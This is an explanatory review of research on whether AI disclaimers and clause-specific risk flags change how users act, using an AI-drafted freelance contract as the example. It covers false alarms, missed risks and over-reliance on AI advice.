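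Without a warning, participants rated false headlines as somewhat or very accurate 29% of the time. This fell to 19% with a "Disputed" tag and 16% with "Rated false". An earlier experiment by Pennycook and Rand, which Clayton and colleagues discuss, found a drop of only 3.7 percentage points from a "Disputed" tag, so the ten-point drop here may be at the high end.

People who saw the general warning lowered their ratings of true headlines about as much as those of false ones, so the warning did not help them tell the two apart. This fits the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, in which a blanket disclaimer casts the same doubt on every clause.

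A disclaimer at the top of the reply may not prepare users to take later flags seriously. Clayton and colleagues tested this idea directly and found that the tags worked about equally well whether or not people had seen the general warning first. Purmehdi's meta-analysis offers some support for the idea, with a large effect (0.49) when a warning also appeared away from the product, for example in advertisements, but that figure comes from just six results.

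Adding specific tags may have offset one side effect of the general warning. The warning reduced belief in true headlines by 0.12 points among people who saw no tags, but the estimated effect was close to zero among those who also saw "Rated false" tags (−0.12 + 0.14 = 0.02). Perhaps people who saw the tags directed their suspicion at the tagged headlines instead. This is weak evidence that flags can undo the side effects of a disclaimer, because it is a single result among many comparisons and the equivalent difference for "Disputed" tags was not statistically significant.

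### Timing and wording in the headline experiment

Besides being specific, the tags appeared with the headline, immediately before the question about its accuracy, whereas people saw the general warning once, at the beginning. Clayton and colleagues suggest that this immediacy may explain why the tags' effect took precedence. Nobody saw the general warning repeated under every headline, or a list of false headlines before they started, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of flagging a specific headline from the effect of timing.

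The "Disputed" and "Rated false" tags differed only in wording. They had the same position and timing and cited the same fact-checkers, but "Rated false" lowered belief by 0.11 points more than "Disputed", which leaves open the possibility that the story is true. In a contract, "you may want to review this clause" is vague in the same way, so "California law very likely voids this ban" should be more persuasive. But a drafting tool cannot simply choose the bluntest wording. The fact-checkers had already established that the headlines were false, while the law on a freelancer's non-compete is unsettled enough to require the "very likely".

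Clayton and colleagues also expected people to resist tags on headlines that suited their politics, but they found no consistent resistance. This is relevant to the owner because she wants clause 7 to be valid. The only significant difference was that opponents of Donald Trump responded more strongly than his supporters to "Rated false" tags on anti-Trump headlines. The researchers think people may have been easier to persuade because they did not already know the stories. The owner's position is different because she asked for the ban herself and may have relied on similar ones for years.

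The tags made people believe the headlines less, but neither tag measurably reduced their stated willingness to share them on Facebook. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2024) reports an experiment with 2,049 people, some of whom saw warning labels on false information. Labels from the platform, fact-checkers or an AI system reduced people's stated intention to share it, but labels from other social media users did not. Both findings are about what people said they would share, so they don't show whether warnings change actual sharing.

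Horne also found that labels from AI reduced trust in false information slightly more than labels from the other sources. Their advantage over all the others was clearest among people who had little trust in news organizations. People do not automatically dismiss a warning because it comes from AI, which is encouraging for drafting tools. But an AI system that criticises somebody else's post is more credible than an assistant that flags a clause it has just written. The owner could wonder why the assistant included clause 7, and the flag may be more convincing if the assistant mentions that she asked for the ban.

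### Specific risks in company reports

People make quick decisions about headlines and household chemicals. Investors who read a company's annual report have more time and more money at stake, and the report is closer to a contract in length and style. Since December 2005, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required companies to describe their most important risks in a separate section of the report. It has also told them to avoid generic risks that could apply to any company. In one case, an SEC reviewer said that a short note by the building-materials company Eagle Materials, about how economic and market conditions affect its pension assets, was "too broad and generic".

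Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, wanted to know whether such details make any difference to readers. They used software that recognises names and figures in text, and calculated a score for each company's risk section:

Specificity = (names of people, places and organizations + percentages + sums of money + times + dates) / total words

A company that says its China business depends on Microsoft scores higher than one that says a "geographic segment" depends on "one supplier". On average, about five words in every 100 were specific in this sense. To check the software's scores, Hope and colleagues asked accounting students to rate a sample of the documents by hand. The 94 ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with the scores, which is respectable but leaves plenty of disagreement.

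The score measures detail, which is only part of what makes a warning useful. "Your studio in Oakland, founded in 2019, may have a problem with its contract" contains a place and a date but gives the owner almost no help. "This ban is probably void, so you could not rely on it" would score zero because it contains neither, even though it tells the owner what the problem is and how it affects them.

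Hope and colleagues examined 14,865 annual reports from 2006 to 2011. Share prices moved more in the three days around a report's release when its risk section was more specific. The effect was small. When specificity was one standard deviation higher, prices moved an additional 0.08 percentage points, compared with an average movement of about 4%. Trading volume was also about 2% higher, although the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

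Companies that write specific risk sections could differ from others in ways that also move their share prices. To test for this, the researchers assigned each company's 2006 score to its reports from 2001 to 2004, before the SEC required the section. The scores did not predict price movements in those years, so a permanent difference between companies is a less likely explanation. The test does not rule out that companies write in more detail in years when they have more news.

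Price movements were most strongly related to amounts of money and dates, and were not significantly related to names. If the same is true of contracts, a flag on clause 9 should show how quickly the late charges would exceed the designer's fee. The tool can calculate this quickly, and the owner may never do it herself.

### Better judgment or more comfort

A larger price movement means that investors reacted to the information, but they could have reacted badly. The second part of the study offers some evidence on how good their judgment was. Morgan Stanley requires its analysts to forecast a share's price in a normal, a good and a bad case. If analysts understand how risky a company is, their normal forecast should turn out to be further off when the gap between their good and bad forecasts is wider.

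Hope and colleagues compared companies whose risk sections were in the top fifth for specificity with those in the bottom fifth, using 627 annual observations. The gap in forecasts reliably predicted later errors only for companies with specific risk sections. Those companies' forecasts also had narrower gaps and smaller errors. This is the only result from the studies here in which readers of specific warnings seem to have judged an uncertain risk more accurately. The readers were professionals at one bank, and comparing only the two extreme groups makes the difference look larger than it would across all companies.

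Specific detail may instead reassure less experienced readers. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments* describes experiments in which specific information about the causes of a risk made people more willing to invest, because the uncertainty felt more knowable. *Fruitless effort?* reports two experiments on how companies say they manage risk, in which nonprofessional investors who read a specific account made more favourable judgments than those who read none.

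This may be reasonable, since a risk that a company understands can be less worrying than one it barely mentions. But it complicates the question of whether people act more often on specific warnings. A flag that explains in detail why California voids non-competes might reassure the owner that the assistant has handled the problem, and she might then leave the clause in place. Putting the consequence and the next step before the explanation would make that mistake less likely.

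### Testing flags on a contract

None of these experiments involved a contract, and some are better evidence than others of what a user would do with one. Frantz watched people handle chemicals, so his results are the best evidence of behaviour. Laughery and colleagues collected ratings and intentions, and Clayton and colleagues mainly collected beliefs. The investors in the study of annual reports traded with real money, but nobody could observe whether they had read the risk section.

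The warnings in the experiments were also accurate. The drain cleaner was hazardous and the tagged headlines were false, so any increase in caution towards them counted as an improvement. But a drafting tool will sometimes flag a sound clause, and an owner who deletes every flagged clause will lose terms that protect her.

Researchers could test this directly by giving people the same flawed contract with different warnings and recording whether clause 7 is still in the version they send. One group would get only the disclaimer, a second a flag beside the clause, and a third the identical flag in a list at the end. Comparing the second and third groups would separate the effect of position from that of wording, as Frantz did with his labels. Adding a sound but unusual clause with no flag would show whether people became more careful about the real problem or just deleted more.

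Such a test would need many more participants than Frantz had. Suppose 29% of people who saw the disclaimer made a mistake and 19% of those who saw a flag did, the same gap that Clayton and colleagues found for "Disputed" tags. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 285 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and with 20 in each group they would probably miss it.

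## What experiments with AI advice have found

AI advice is often right, so a warning does harm if it drives users away from good advice. Researchers therefore look for both *over-reliance*, which means following AI output when it is wrong, and *under-reliance*, which means rejecting it when it is right. The studio owner would be over-relying if she assumed that clause 7 was valid because the assistant wrote it without comment, and under-relying if a disclaimer made her so wary of the whole draft that she deleted a sound clause.

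### A disclaimer against highlighted words

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested both a blanket disclaimer and a warning attached to particular words. They recruited 400 US crowdworkers and kept the 397 who passed attention checks. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. The LSAT questions test reasoning and careful reading, so participants did not need to know any law.

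Participants answered each question alone, read advice generated with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then answered again. On the logic questions, the researchers showed correct and incorrect advice equally often. Right answers earned a bonus of up to $0.26 on top of a base payment of $1.28.

The control group saw a recommended answer and an explanation. The disclaimer group saw the same text followed by a reminder to verify it, because the chatbot might lack "complete information about your context". The reminder was the same whether the advice was good or bad.

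Another group saw the control text with some words in colour. A language model calculates a probability for each word, or part of a word, as it writes. Bo and colleagues coloured a word red if its probability was below about 37% and pink if it was between about 37% and 61%, and told participants that the colours meant "uncertain" and "slightly uncertain". The remaining group read an argument that supported an answer without stating it, so they had to work out the recommendation themselves.

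### Three measures of reliance

A second answer shows a choice between the participant's own view and the AI's only if the two differed to begin with. Bo and colleagues therefore left out cases where the participant's first answer already matched the advice, which kept about 87% of the logic answers. They then calculated three figures for each group:

Reliance on good advice = good advice followed / all good advice

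Self-reliance against bad advice = bad advice rejected / all bad advice

Appropriate reliance ratio = reliance on good advice / (1 − self-reliance against bad advice)

Advice is "good" here if following it would have improved the participant's answer. If a participant and GPT-4o gave different wrong answers to a logic question, switching to GPT-4o's answer counts as following bad advice, because the new answer is no better.

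The ratio divides the rate at which people followed good advice by the rate at which they followed bad advice. At a ratio of 1, people were just as likely to follow bad advice as good, and a higher ratio means they distinguished the two better. But someone who followed 10% of good advice and 5% of bad advice would score 2, higher than every group in the experiment, despite ignoring 90% of the good advice. The ratio therefore makes sense only alongside the other two figures.

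These were the results for the logic questions:

| Version of the advice | Reliance on good advice | Self-reliance against bad advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.62 |
| Highlighted words | 0.52 | 0.62 | 1.35 |
| Unstated answer | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1.54 |

The control group followed 66% of good advice and 56% of bad advice, so its members were poor at telling the two apart. People who saw the disclaimer followed 71% of good advice and 44% of bad advice. They were the only group whose ratio of good to bad advice followed was significantly higher than the control group's (p = .04).

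Highlighting made people significantly better at rejecting bad advice, but they also followed less of the good advice. That drop could be due to chance (p = .1), but if real, it cancels out most of the benefit. Given equal amounts of good and bad advice, the rates in the table mean that people made the right choice about 55% of the time in the control group, 57% with highlighting and 64% with the disclaimer.

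This result counts against the expectation that a targeted warning works better than a general one. It also differs from Clayton and colleagues' headline experiment, in which a general warning reduced belief in true and false headlines about equally.

The disclaimer's advantage over highlighting may be due to chance, though, because Bo and colleagues compared each version with the control group and did not report a test of the gap between 1.62 and 1.35. The disclaimer did not significantly increase the number of correct final answers either. Across all the groups, accuracy on the logic questions rose from 36.0% before the advice to 46.1% after it. It would have reached 62.1% if people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and GPT-4o's.

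On the estimation task, none of the three versions significantly improved the ratio. Because people can follow advice partway, the researchers measured how far each person moved towards it. Somebody who guesses 600, reads advice of 800 and settles on 700 has moved half the distance. They repeated the analysis with three definitions of following the advice: any real movement towards it, movement of more than half the distance, and almost complete adoption. The disclaimer group's ratio was higher than the control group's under all three (1.17 against 1.07, 1.38 against 1.32, and 1.91 against 1.45), but differences of that size could easily arise by chance.

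The researchers also asked how confident people were before and after the advice. On the logic questions, confidence rose more when people made the wrong choice about the advice than when they made the right one. The disclaimer helped somewhat, since among people who saw it and followed the advice, confidence rose less when the advice was bad. For a contract, confidence could matter as much as the answer itself, because an owner who is sure of her draft has little reason to pay a lawyer to read it.

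### Why the highlights are a poor test of risk flags

Highlighted words show only a place in the text, so they are more like "clause 7 in yellow" than like the sample note on clause 7.

Highlighting low-probability words may mark the wrong part of a clause, because a word's probability measures how predictable the wording is. In clause 7, a model might split its probability between "two years" and "24 months", which mean the same thing, but produce "shall not compete" with near certainty because so many contracts contain the phrase. The harmless words would then be highlighted, while the void ban would not. Bo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and cite earlier work on computer code in which highlighting the parts that people were likely to edit worked better. Their participants rated highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than the control version.

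The disclaimer was an instruction to "verify this information", and people could hardly mistake what to check because each piece of advice recommended one answer. In a contract with 15 clauses, the same sentence leaves the owner to decide which clause to check.

Warning people in words that a specific answer is uncertain can greatly affect whether they rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave 25 people a game with difficult questions about capital cities. Participants saw only the opening words of an AI agent's reply and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer later. They chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when the reply began with doubt, such as "I'm not sure, maybe", but relied on the reply nearly 90% of the time when it began plainly, with words like "The answer is".

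Another 25 people played 50 rounds with complete answers and feedback, in a version where the agent expressed doubt only when it was wrong. They relied on 7% of the doubtful answers in the early rounds and about 1% after 20 rounds. These conditions were very favourable for a warning because participants could freely look up answers, the agent's doubts were always justified, and few participants would already have known the capital of Palau. By contrast, the studio owner has her own view of clause 7 and may have to pay a lawyer to check it.

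The experiment by Bo and colleagues was also too short to show habituation. The median participant finished in under ten minutes and saw four pieces of advice, so people in the disclaimer group saw the reminder only four times. Bo and colleagues doubt that the effect would last, and suggest that static disclaimers may work best for new users or in tools that people open only occasionally.

### Whether users can check the answer

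By the earlier Bayes argument, a disclaimer that appears under every answer gives people no information about which answers are wrong. Perhaps it helped them separate good advice from bad by prompting them to compare the AI's reasoning with the question, which contained everything they needed. That would also explain why it did not clearly help with the jars, where nobody could count the hidden beans. If people did check more carefully, they did so quickly, since the disclaimer group spent about as long on the advice as the control group.

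An experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) fits this explanation. The researchers asked 175 university students to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. For some students, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and for the rest it was the other way round. All the students had passed a practice test, so they could do the task without help. An AI system then recommended a diagnosis for each of 60 samples. It was wrong about ten of them, always those with 40% dark cells and 60% light.

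The researchers told one group of students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told a second group that 80% were correct, and gave a third group no figure. The two statements contain the same information, and both are blanket warnings because they apply equally to every sample.

| What students learned about the AI | Errors on the ten samples the AI got wrong | Errors on similar samples after the AI was switched off |
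|---|---|---|
| No figure | 29% | 19% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |

Students who read that 20% of the advice was wrong made fewer than half as many errors on the samples with wrong advice as students who received no figure. The two groups did about equally well on the remaining samples, so the extra caution did little harm. But the reduction in errors was statistically significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase, when students without a figure had begun to follow the AI more often. After the researchers switched off the AI, the groups did not differ significantly.

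Students who received no figure later estimated that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, which was closer to the true rate of 17% than the other two groups' estimates. They had apparently noticed its mistakes but still followed it more often, which suggests that the warning mainly kept people careful from the beginning.

In a further experiment, Vicente and Matute found that a general message about possible AI errors and biases, without a percentage, also made people less likely to adopt the AI's bias. When they added a group who worked without AI, people who had both the AI and the warning still made more mistakes than that group, so the warning offset only part of the harm from bad advice.

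A drafting tool's provider could adapt the wording about errors if it had measured how often the tool's drafts were defective. "One in five of our contracts contains a clause that a court may not enforce" is still a blanket disclaimer, but it gives the owner much more information than "this is not legal advice". The students could compare the cells in front of them, but even with that warning, the owner cannot discover that clause 7 is void by rereading it, because the rule is in a California statute.

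### Asking a chatbot about the law

People with legal questions often cannot check the answers, and warnings seem to have had less effect on them. *Beyond a Reasonable Doubt?* (2025), a Princeton senior thesis, reports a survey experiment with more than 900 participants, 21% of whom had already used an AI chatbot for legal advice. The great majority of those users had found the advice credible and acted on it.

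The experiment randomly assigned participants to five groups. Three saw a weak, medium or strong warning modelled on those in popular chatbots, one saw a marketing claim about GPT-4's performance on the bar exam, and a control group saw neither. Participants read a legal scenario, said what they would do, asked a chatbot for advice and then gave their opinion of it. The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in the chatbot or reliance on it. Evidence that stronger warnings had a modest effect was inconclusive.

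The thesis experiment could have missed a small effect. With equal groups of about 180 people, comparing one warning with the control group would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. The general warning in the headline experiment reduced belief in false headlines by only 0.08. The thesis gives reason to doubt that an ordinary chatbot disclaimer greatly reduces trust in legal advice, but it does not show that the disclaimer has no effect. It also did not test a warning about a specific error in the chatbot's answer.

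In a 2024 Stanford class report, law and design students describe 43 interviews with US adults, about half in a family courthouse and the rest over Zoom. The interviewers asked each person to imagine coming home to an eviction notice, then to seek help from ChatGPT, Bing Chat or Google Bard.

Average trust in the tool rose from 2.3 to 3.4 on a scale from 0 to 6 after people had used it, even though the chatbots' replies, when the project began, generally directed users to a lawyer or legal aid organisation. There was no control group, so it is unclear whether trust would have risen further without these referrals. People's stated trust also did not always match their behaviour, as some who said they did not trust the chatbot accepted details from its answer without question, such as the number of days a local law required.

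The interviewers also asked how useful various additions would be, again from 0 to 6.

| Possible addition | Average rating |
|---|---|
| List of websites with more information | 5.3 |
| Way to tell the tool where the user is | 4.8 |
| Mark showing that experts had approved the information | 4.3 |
| Warning labels | 3.9 |
| Government logo beside official information | 3.4 |

People rated features that would help them check an answer, or fit it to their situation, more highly than warnings. A location setting, for example, would help determine whether the condition in the sample note, "if California law governs this contract", applies. But none of the interviewees clicked the button Bard already had for checking its answer against a web search.

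The Stanford students recommended placing warnings next to information that might be wrong. They also suggested that a chatbot could respond to words such as "served" or "court date" by offering a follow-up question, such as one about what happens if someone misses a hearing. They did not test either idea.

### Asking people whether a disclaimer influenced them

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) argues that users stop noticing standard AI disclaimers, but its evidence is weak. Fifty-two people rated short passages about finance, medicine and AI, giving 378 sets of ratings. Each passage had no disclaimer, a disclaimer at the end in ordinary or bold type, or a banner at the top. For each passage, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion.

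The disclaimer's influence was rated 3.12 on average with no disclaimer, 3.23 with one in ordinary type, 3.40 with bold and 3.26 with a banner. These differences were not statistically significant. People who had seen no disclaimer still gave its influence a middling score, which raises doubts about the question. They may have been rating something else, such as how cautious they felt in general.

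In the AI passages, the top banner scored 3.11 and no disclaimer scored 3.12. That difference is far too small to support Todkar's view that it shows signs of "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring parts of a screen that look like advertisements or routine notices. Each average probably rests on about 40 ratings, and with ratings this spread out, chance alone would typically produce differences of around 0.3. The 3.12 is also identical to the average for all three subjects without a disclaimer, so the comparison may mix AI passages with passages on finance and medicine.

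In a written answer, one participant said that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in what it said. Adding "I may be wrong" to every draft could therefore make some people trust the drafts more. One comment cannot show how common this reaction is, but the possibility is worth testing.

Todkar recommends comparing static disclaimers with warnings tied to specific claims. None of the experiments above compares a static disclaimer with a flag that explains what is wrong. Bo and colleagues come closest, but their participants were not working on their own documents.

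### Warnings about a biased writing assistant

A drafting tool also influences users by supplying words and ideas. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected the opinions they expressed both in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

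Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues later tested whether a general warning could prevent this kind of shift. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, they told some participants about the assistant's bias before writing and others immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the change in attitudes. Most people who saw the biased suggestions thought the AI was reasonable and balanced, and denied that it had influenced them.

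A warning about bias can work in other settings. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic policy with a version of ChatGPT instructed to change their minds. Some first read that the model's training data favoured the political party they opposed, and this made the model less persuasive. These participants had a reason to take the warning personally, and they were openly arguing with the chatbot, which makes an attempt at persuasion easier to notice than when a tool suggests how to finish one's own sentence.

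However, the warning may have led some people to reject sound arguments, because the researchers had told ChatGPT to stay truthful and to argue for the consensus among economists. Bo and colleagues measured this kind of under-reliance with their logic questions.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests why warnings may fail with writing assistants in particular. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had already determined which ideas they saw. A writer who heeds a warning and examines every suggestion still cannot examine ideas the assistant never suggested. The researchers say their work was not strictly causal. Their assistant was also deliberately opinionated, so an ordinary drafting tool may have a weaker effect.

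The studio owner has a similar difficulty with terms missing from her contract. She can read clause 7 and decide whether she likes it, but she is unlikely to realize from "AI can make mistakes" that the draft has no term covering who will own the finished designs. A flag on an existing clause would not help either. The tool would need to list the common terms it left out, which it could do in a scope statement.

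## False alarms, missed risks and how many flags to raise

The assistant that wrote the studio's contract could flag every clause that might cause trouble, or only the few it is surest about. Flagging more clauses produces more false alarms, while flagging fewer leaves more *missed risks*, which are defective clauses without a flag. The right number of flags depends on how often the tool makes each kind of mistake and how much that mistake harms the user.

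### Three measures of accuracy

Hit rate = flagged defective clauses / all defective clauses

False-alarm rate = flagged sound clauses / all sound clauses

Positive predictive value = flagged defective clauses / all flagged clauses

Researchers who test AI systems usually call the hit rate "recall" and positive predictive value (PPV) "precision". PPV is the chance that a flag is right, which was about 47% in the earlier example with Bayes' rule. It depends on how common defects are as well as on the tool. If *b* is the share of clauses that are defective, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate:

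PPV = (h × b) / [h × b + f × (1 − b)]

The table compares two false-alarm rates for a tool that catches 85% of defects. The example is an invented contract with 40 clauses, four of them defective, and the decimals are averages over many such contracts.

| | 10% of sound clauses flagged | 2% of sound clauses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Defective clauses flagged | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Sound clauses flagged | 3.6 | 0.7 |
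| Total flags | 7.0 | 4.1 |
| PPV | 49% | 83% |
| Defective clauses without a flag | 0.6 | 0.6 |

This contract has nine sound clauses for every defective one, so even a 10% false-alarm rate produces slightly more false alarms than correct flags. If the tool caught every defect but still flagged 10% of sound clauses, only 53% of its flags would be correct. Reducing false alarms makes the flags much more trustworthy, but the tool still misses 0.6 defects.

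If only one of the 40 clauses were defective, the share of flags that are correct (PPV) would fall to 18% at the higher false-alarm rate and 52% at the lower one. So as a provider's drafts improve, its checker has to become more selective, or a growing share of its flags will be wrong.

### One model on five contracts

The same effect appears in real contracts. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on five non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) and 95 rules from one company's internal guidelines. The model decided whether each contract complied with each rule, making 475 decisions in all. The company's staff had produced or checked the correct answers. "Non-compliant" here means that a term departs from the company's preferences, but it may still be legal.

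| Contract | Share of items that were non-compliant | Hit rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDA-1 | 23% | 81% | 50% |
| NDA-5 | 15% | 59% | 26% |
| NDA-2 | 14% | 82% | 32% |
| NDA-3 | 11% | 61% | 30% |
| NDA-4 | 5% | 57% | 18% |

Half of the flags were right on the contract with the most problems, compared with fewer than one in five on the contract with the fewest. These figures imply that the model flagged roughly 15% to 29% of compliant items. NDA-4 had one of the lowest false-alarm rates, but it had so few real problems that most of its flags were still wrong.

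The shares in the table come from the accuracy of a baseline that called every item compliant. They may be inexact, because they don't match Malik and colleagues' statement that about 70% of the decisions were compliant.

That baseline also shows why a single accuracy figure is a poor guide. It was right 86.5% of the time on average without finding any problems, while GPT-4.1 was right 75.8% of the time. A drafting tool could therefore advertise high accuracy without flagging any risks.

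### Acting on a flag and trusting its absence

Human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished between acting when an alarm goes off and trusting that all is well when it does not. False alarms mainly make people less willing to act on an alarm, while misses mainly make them less willing to trust its silence. If the owner learned that half of the tool's flags were wrong, she would have good reason to dismiss the next one. If a court refused to enforce a clause the tool had not flagged, she would have good reason to stop assuming that unflagged clauses were safe, although she might still take the flags seriously.

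Both lessons depend on feedback, which people who draft contracts rarely get. In the game about capital cities, participants learned within 20 rounds to trust the agent's signals of uncertainty because they saw the right answer each time. An owner who deletes a sound clause after a false alarm may never find out it was sound. A missed risk may emerge only in a dispute years later, or never.

Lawyers who review contracts every week will recognise many false alarms and may start to ignore the tool. A business owner who uses it four times a year may keep following bad flags because she doesn't find out they are wrong. Few complaints about false alarms are therefore weak evidence that a tool for the general public rarely raises them.

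### Trading false alarms for misses

A checker in effect scores each clause by how suspect it seems and flags those above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more defects but also flags more sound clauses. Providers can choose the cut-off, but moving it cannot reduce both missed defects and false alarms at once.

This trade-off varies by model. *LegalHalluLens* (2026) tested four models on 510 contracts and reports two error rates, FAR and FRR. Its accuracy figures are consistent with FAR being how often a model reported a clause that was absent, and FRR how often it missed one that was present. The last two columns apply those rates to the invented contract above, which has four defects.

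| Model | FAR | FRR | Defects caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1% | 4.5% | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 13.4% | 10.8% | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 11.6% | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 18.0% | 3.3 | 2.8 |

Gemini would catch about half a defect more per contract than Llama but raise four more false alarms. Judging whether a clause is defective is harder than finding it, so real flags would probably be less accurate than these figures suggest. The models also made mistakes about the content of 51% to 57% of the clauses they found. A flag can point to the right clause but describe the problem wrongly, and it would still count as a success under the three measures above.

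*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found a similar trade-off when AI models checked legal citations. The models easily spotted citations to the wrong case but had much more trouble with citations to the wrong passage of the right case, partly because they often accepted passages that were merely on the same topic. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 caught 59.8% of these harder errors in court opinions, up from 48.5%, and 82.0% in lawyers' briefs, up from 64.0%. Prompts that tied the model more closely to the cited page helped it catch more, but also made it reject more valid citations. No model combined a high hit rate on these errors with a low false-alarm rate.

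A tool can achieve a high hit rate by flagging almost everything. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) used AI to insert flaws into real contracts, such as missing terms and conflicts with statutes, then asked four models whether each contract contained any discrepancy. On one set of commercial contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged more than 90% of the altered ones, but just under 50% of the contracts it flagged had been altered (its PPV).

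If half of the contracts in that test were unaltered, as the figures suggest, the model also flagged about 96% of those, so its warning was no more informative than a disclaimer. Some of these flags may have been correct, because real contracts can contain flaws that nobody inserted. The models were also small and are now old. But the result shows why a provider's claim to catch "over 90% of risks" means little without a false-alarm rate.

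### Whether a false alarm is cheap

Some developers deliberately accept false alarms. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on adapting large AI models, describes an internal test called ContractScrub in which models look for defects in 44 contracts. Nine lawyers with at least eight years in practice recorded the existing defects and inserted more. The test's main score is the hit rate, on the grounds that "a flagged issue is cheap to dismiss and a missed one is not."

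This view is reasonable if the reader is a lawyer. Someone who knows the law on late-delivery charges can dismiss a mistaken flag on clause 9 in seconds, while a missed defect could cost a client a great deal. Roy Choudhury and colleagues cite *Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino*, in which a contract lacked a waiver of consequential damages (indirect losses such as lost profits). The omission led to a $14.5 million liability, more than twenty times the contract fee.

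The studio owner cannot dismiss a flag so easily. She uses the tool because she doesn't know the law, so she has to follow the flag and perhaps lose a sound clause, pay somebody to check it, or guess. The experiments on habituation also suggest that false alarms leave her with less attention for later flags. The effort of dealing with a false alarm may be trivial for the first flag but not for the seventh.

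A flag is easier to check when it includes its reasons. The research group LegalBenchmarks.ai asked 72 lawyers who used AI what would make them use it more. According to LawSites, 35% put easier verification first, while 21% chose better accuracy. Linking the note on clause 7 to section 16600 would help a lawyer confirm it in a minute. The owner could at least read the statute, but she might struggle to tell how it applies to a freelancer.

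### Accuracy on different kinds of problem

A tool's average accuracy can hide large differences between types of clause. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 models could find 41 kinds of clause in 102 commercial contracts. These included non-competes, caps on liability and fixed damages for a breach. The models read each contract in full and had to quote the relevant passage or reply that there was none. About 30% of the 4,128 questions had a passage to find.

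Liu and colleagues report F1 and F2, two scores that combine precision and recall, with F2 giving more weight to recall. GPT-4.1 scored 0.641 on F1 and 0.672 on F2. If they calculated the scores over all the questions together, readers can work out precision and recall from them.

| Model | PPV (precision) | Hit rate (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45% | 62% |
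| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | 38% | 71% |
| Qwen3 8B | 74% | 41% |

The strict marking lowers the hit rates, because quoting only part of a passage counted as a miss. But the test did not measure whether a clause was any good. A model could get full marks on clause 7 by quoting the non-compete without flagging that it is very likely void.

GPT-4.1 mini, which had about the same overall scores as GPT-4.1, reached an F1 of around 0.9 on clauses that name the governing law but scored close to zero on some rarer ones. These included clauses that leave a party's liability unlimited, which are among those a small business most needs to know about. *There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in medicine, where a model for finding collapsed lungs on X-rays performed worse on untreated patients, for whom a miss is most dangerous.

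False alarms also vary by type of problem. *MARQ* (2026) tested newer models on engineering requirements, which are short statements of what a system must do. Without systems-engineering guidance, Claude Opus 5 wrongly called sound requirements ambiguous 59% of the time on average, but wrongly called them incorrect only 2% of the time. With the guidance, false alarms about ambiguity fell to 30%, but those about incorrectness rose to 22%. GPT-5.6 Sol had high false-alarm rates with and without the guidance.

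Engineering requirements differ from contracts, but in both, the main difficulty is that almost any sentence could be a little clearer. A drafting tool that searches for ambiguity is therefore likely to find it in most clauses. It would be sensible to set a much stricter cut-off for flagging wording problems than legal ones, and to test each category separately after any change to the tool's instructions.

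A model that can draft a contract may not be able to criticise one. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) tested small, openly available models on Japanese contracts. In the drafting test, a model wrote a whole contract from a list of agreed terms. In the review test, it received one clause from the other side and had to identify the client's risks, suggest points to negotiate and rewrite the clause. Claude Opus 5.5 compared the answers with three to six points from a lawyer-supervised commentary.

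The best of these models carried out 83% of the agreed terms when drafting but covered only 24% of the lawyers' points when reviewing. Giving it relevant statutes raised its review score to just under 25%. The drafting score comes from only six contracts, a model could miss a negotiating point without missing a legal defect, and larger models may do much better. Even so, a fluent and complete draft is poor evidence that the tool would notice problems in that draft.

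### Reducing both kinds of error

A provider can reduce both false alarms and misses only by making the checker better at telling defective clauses from sound ones. Malik and colleagues did this by dividing the job into smaller questions. Their system, PolicyGuard, first turns a company's guidelines into logical rules. For example, a contract might fail if it covers spoken information and allows more than ten days to confirm that information in writing.

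For each contract, an AI model answers narrow questions about the text, such as whether the clause covers spoken information and whether the deadline is ten days or less. Ordinary software then applies the rule, so the model never has to decide whether the clause seems risky. For example, a clause with a 30-day deadline gets a flag because both conditions hold.

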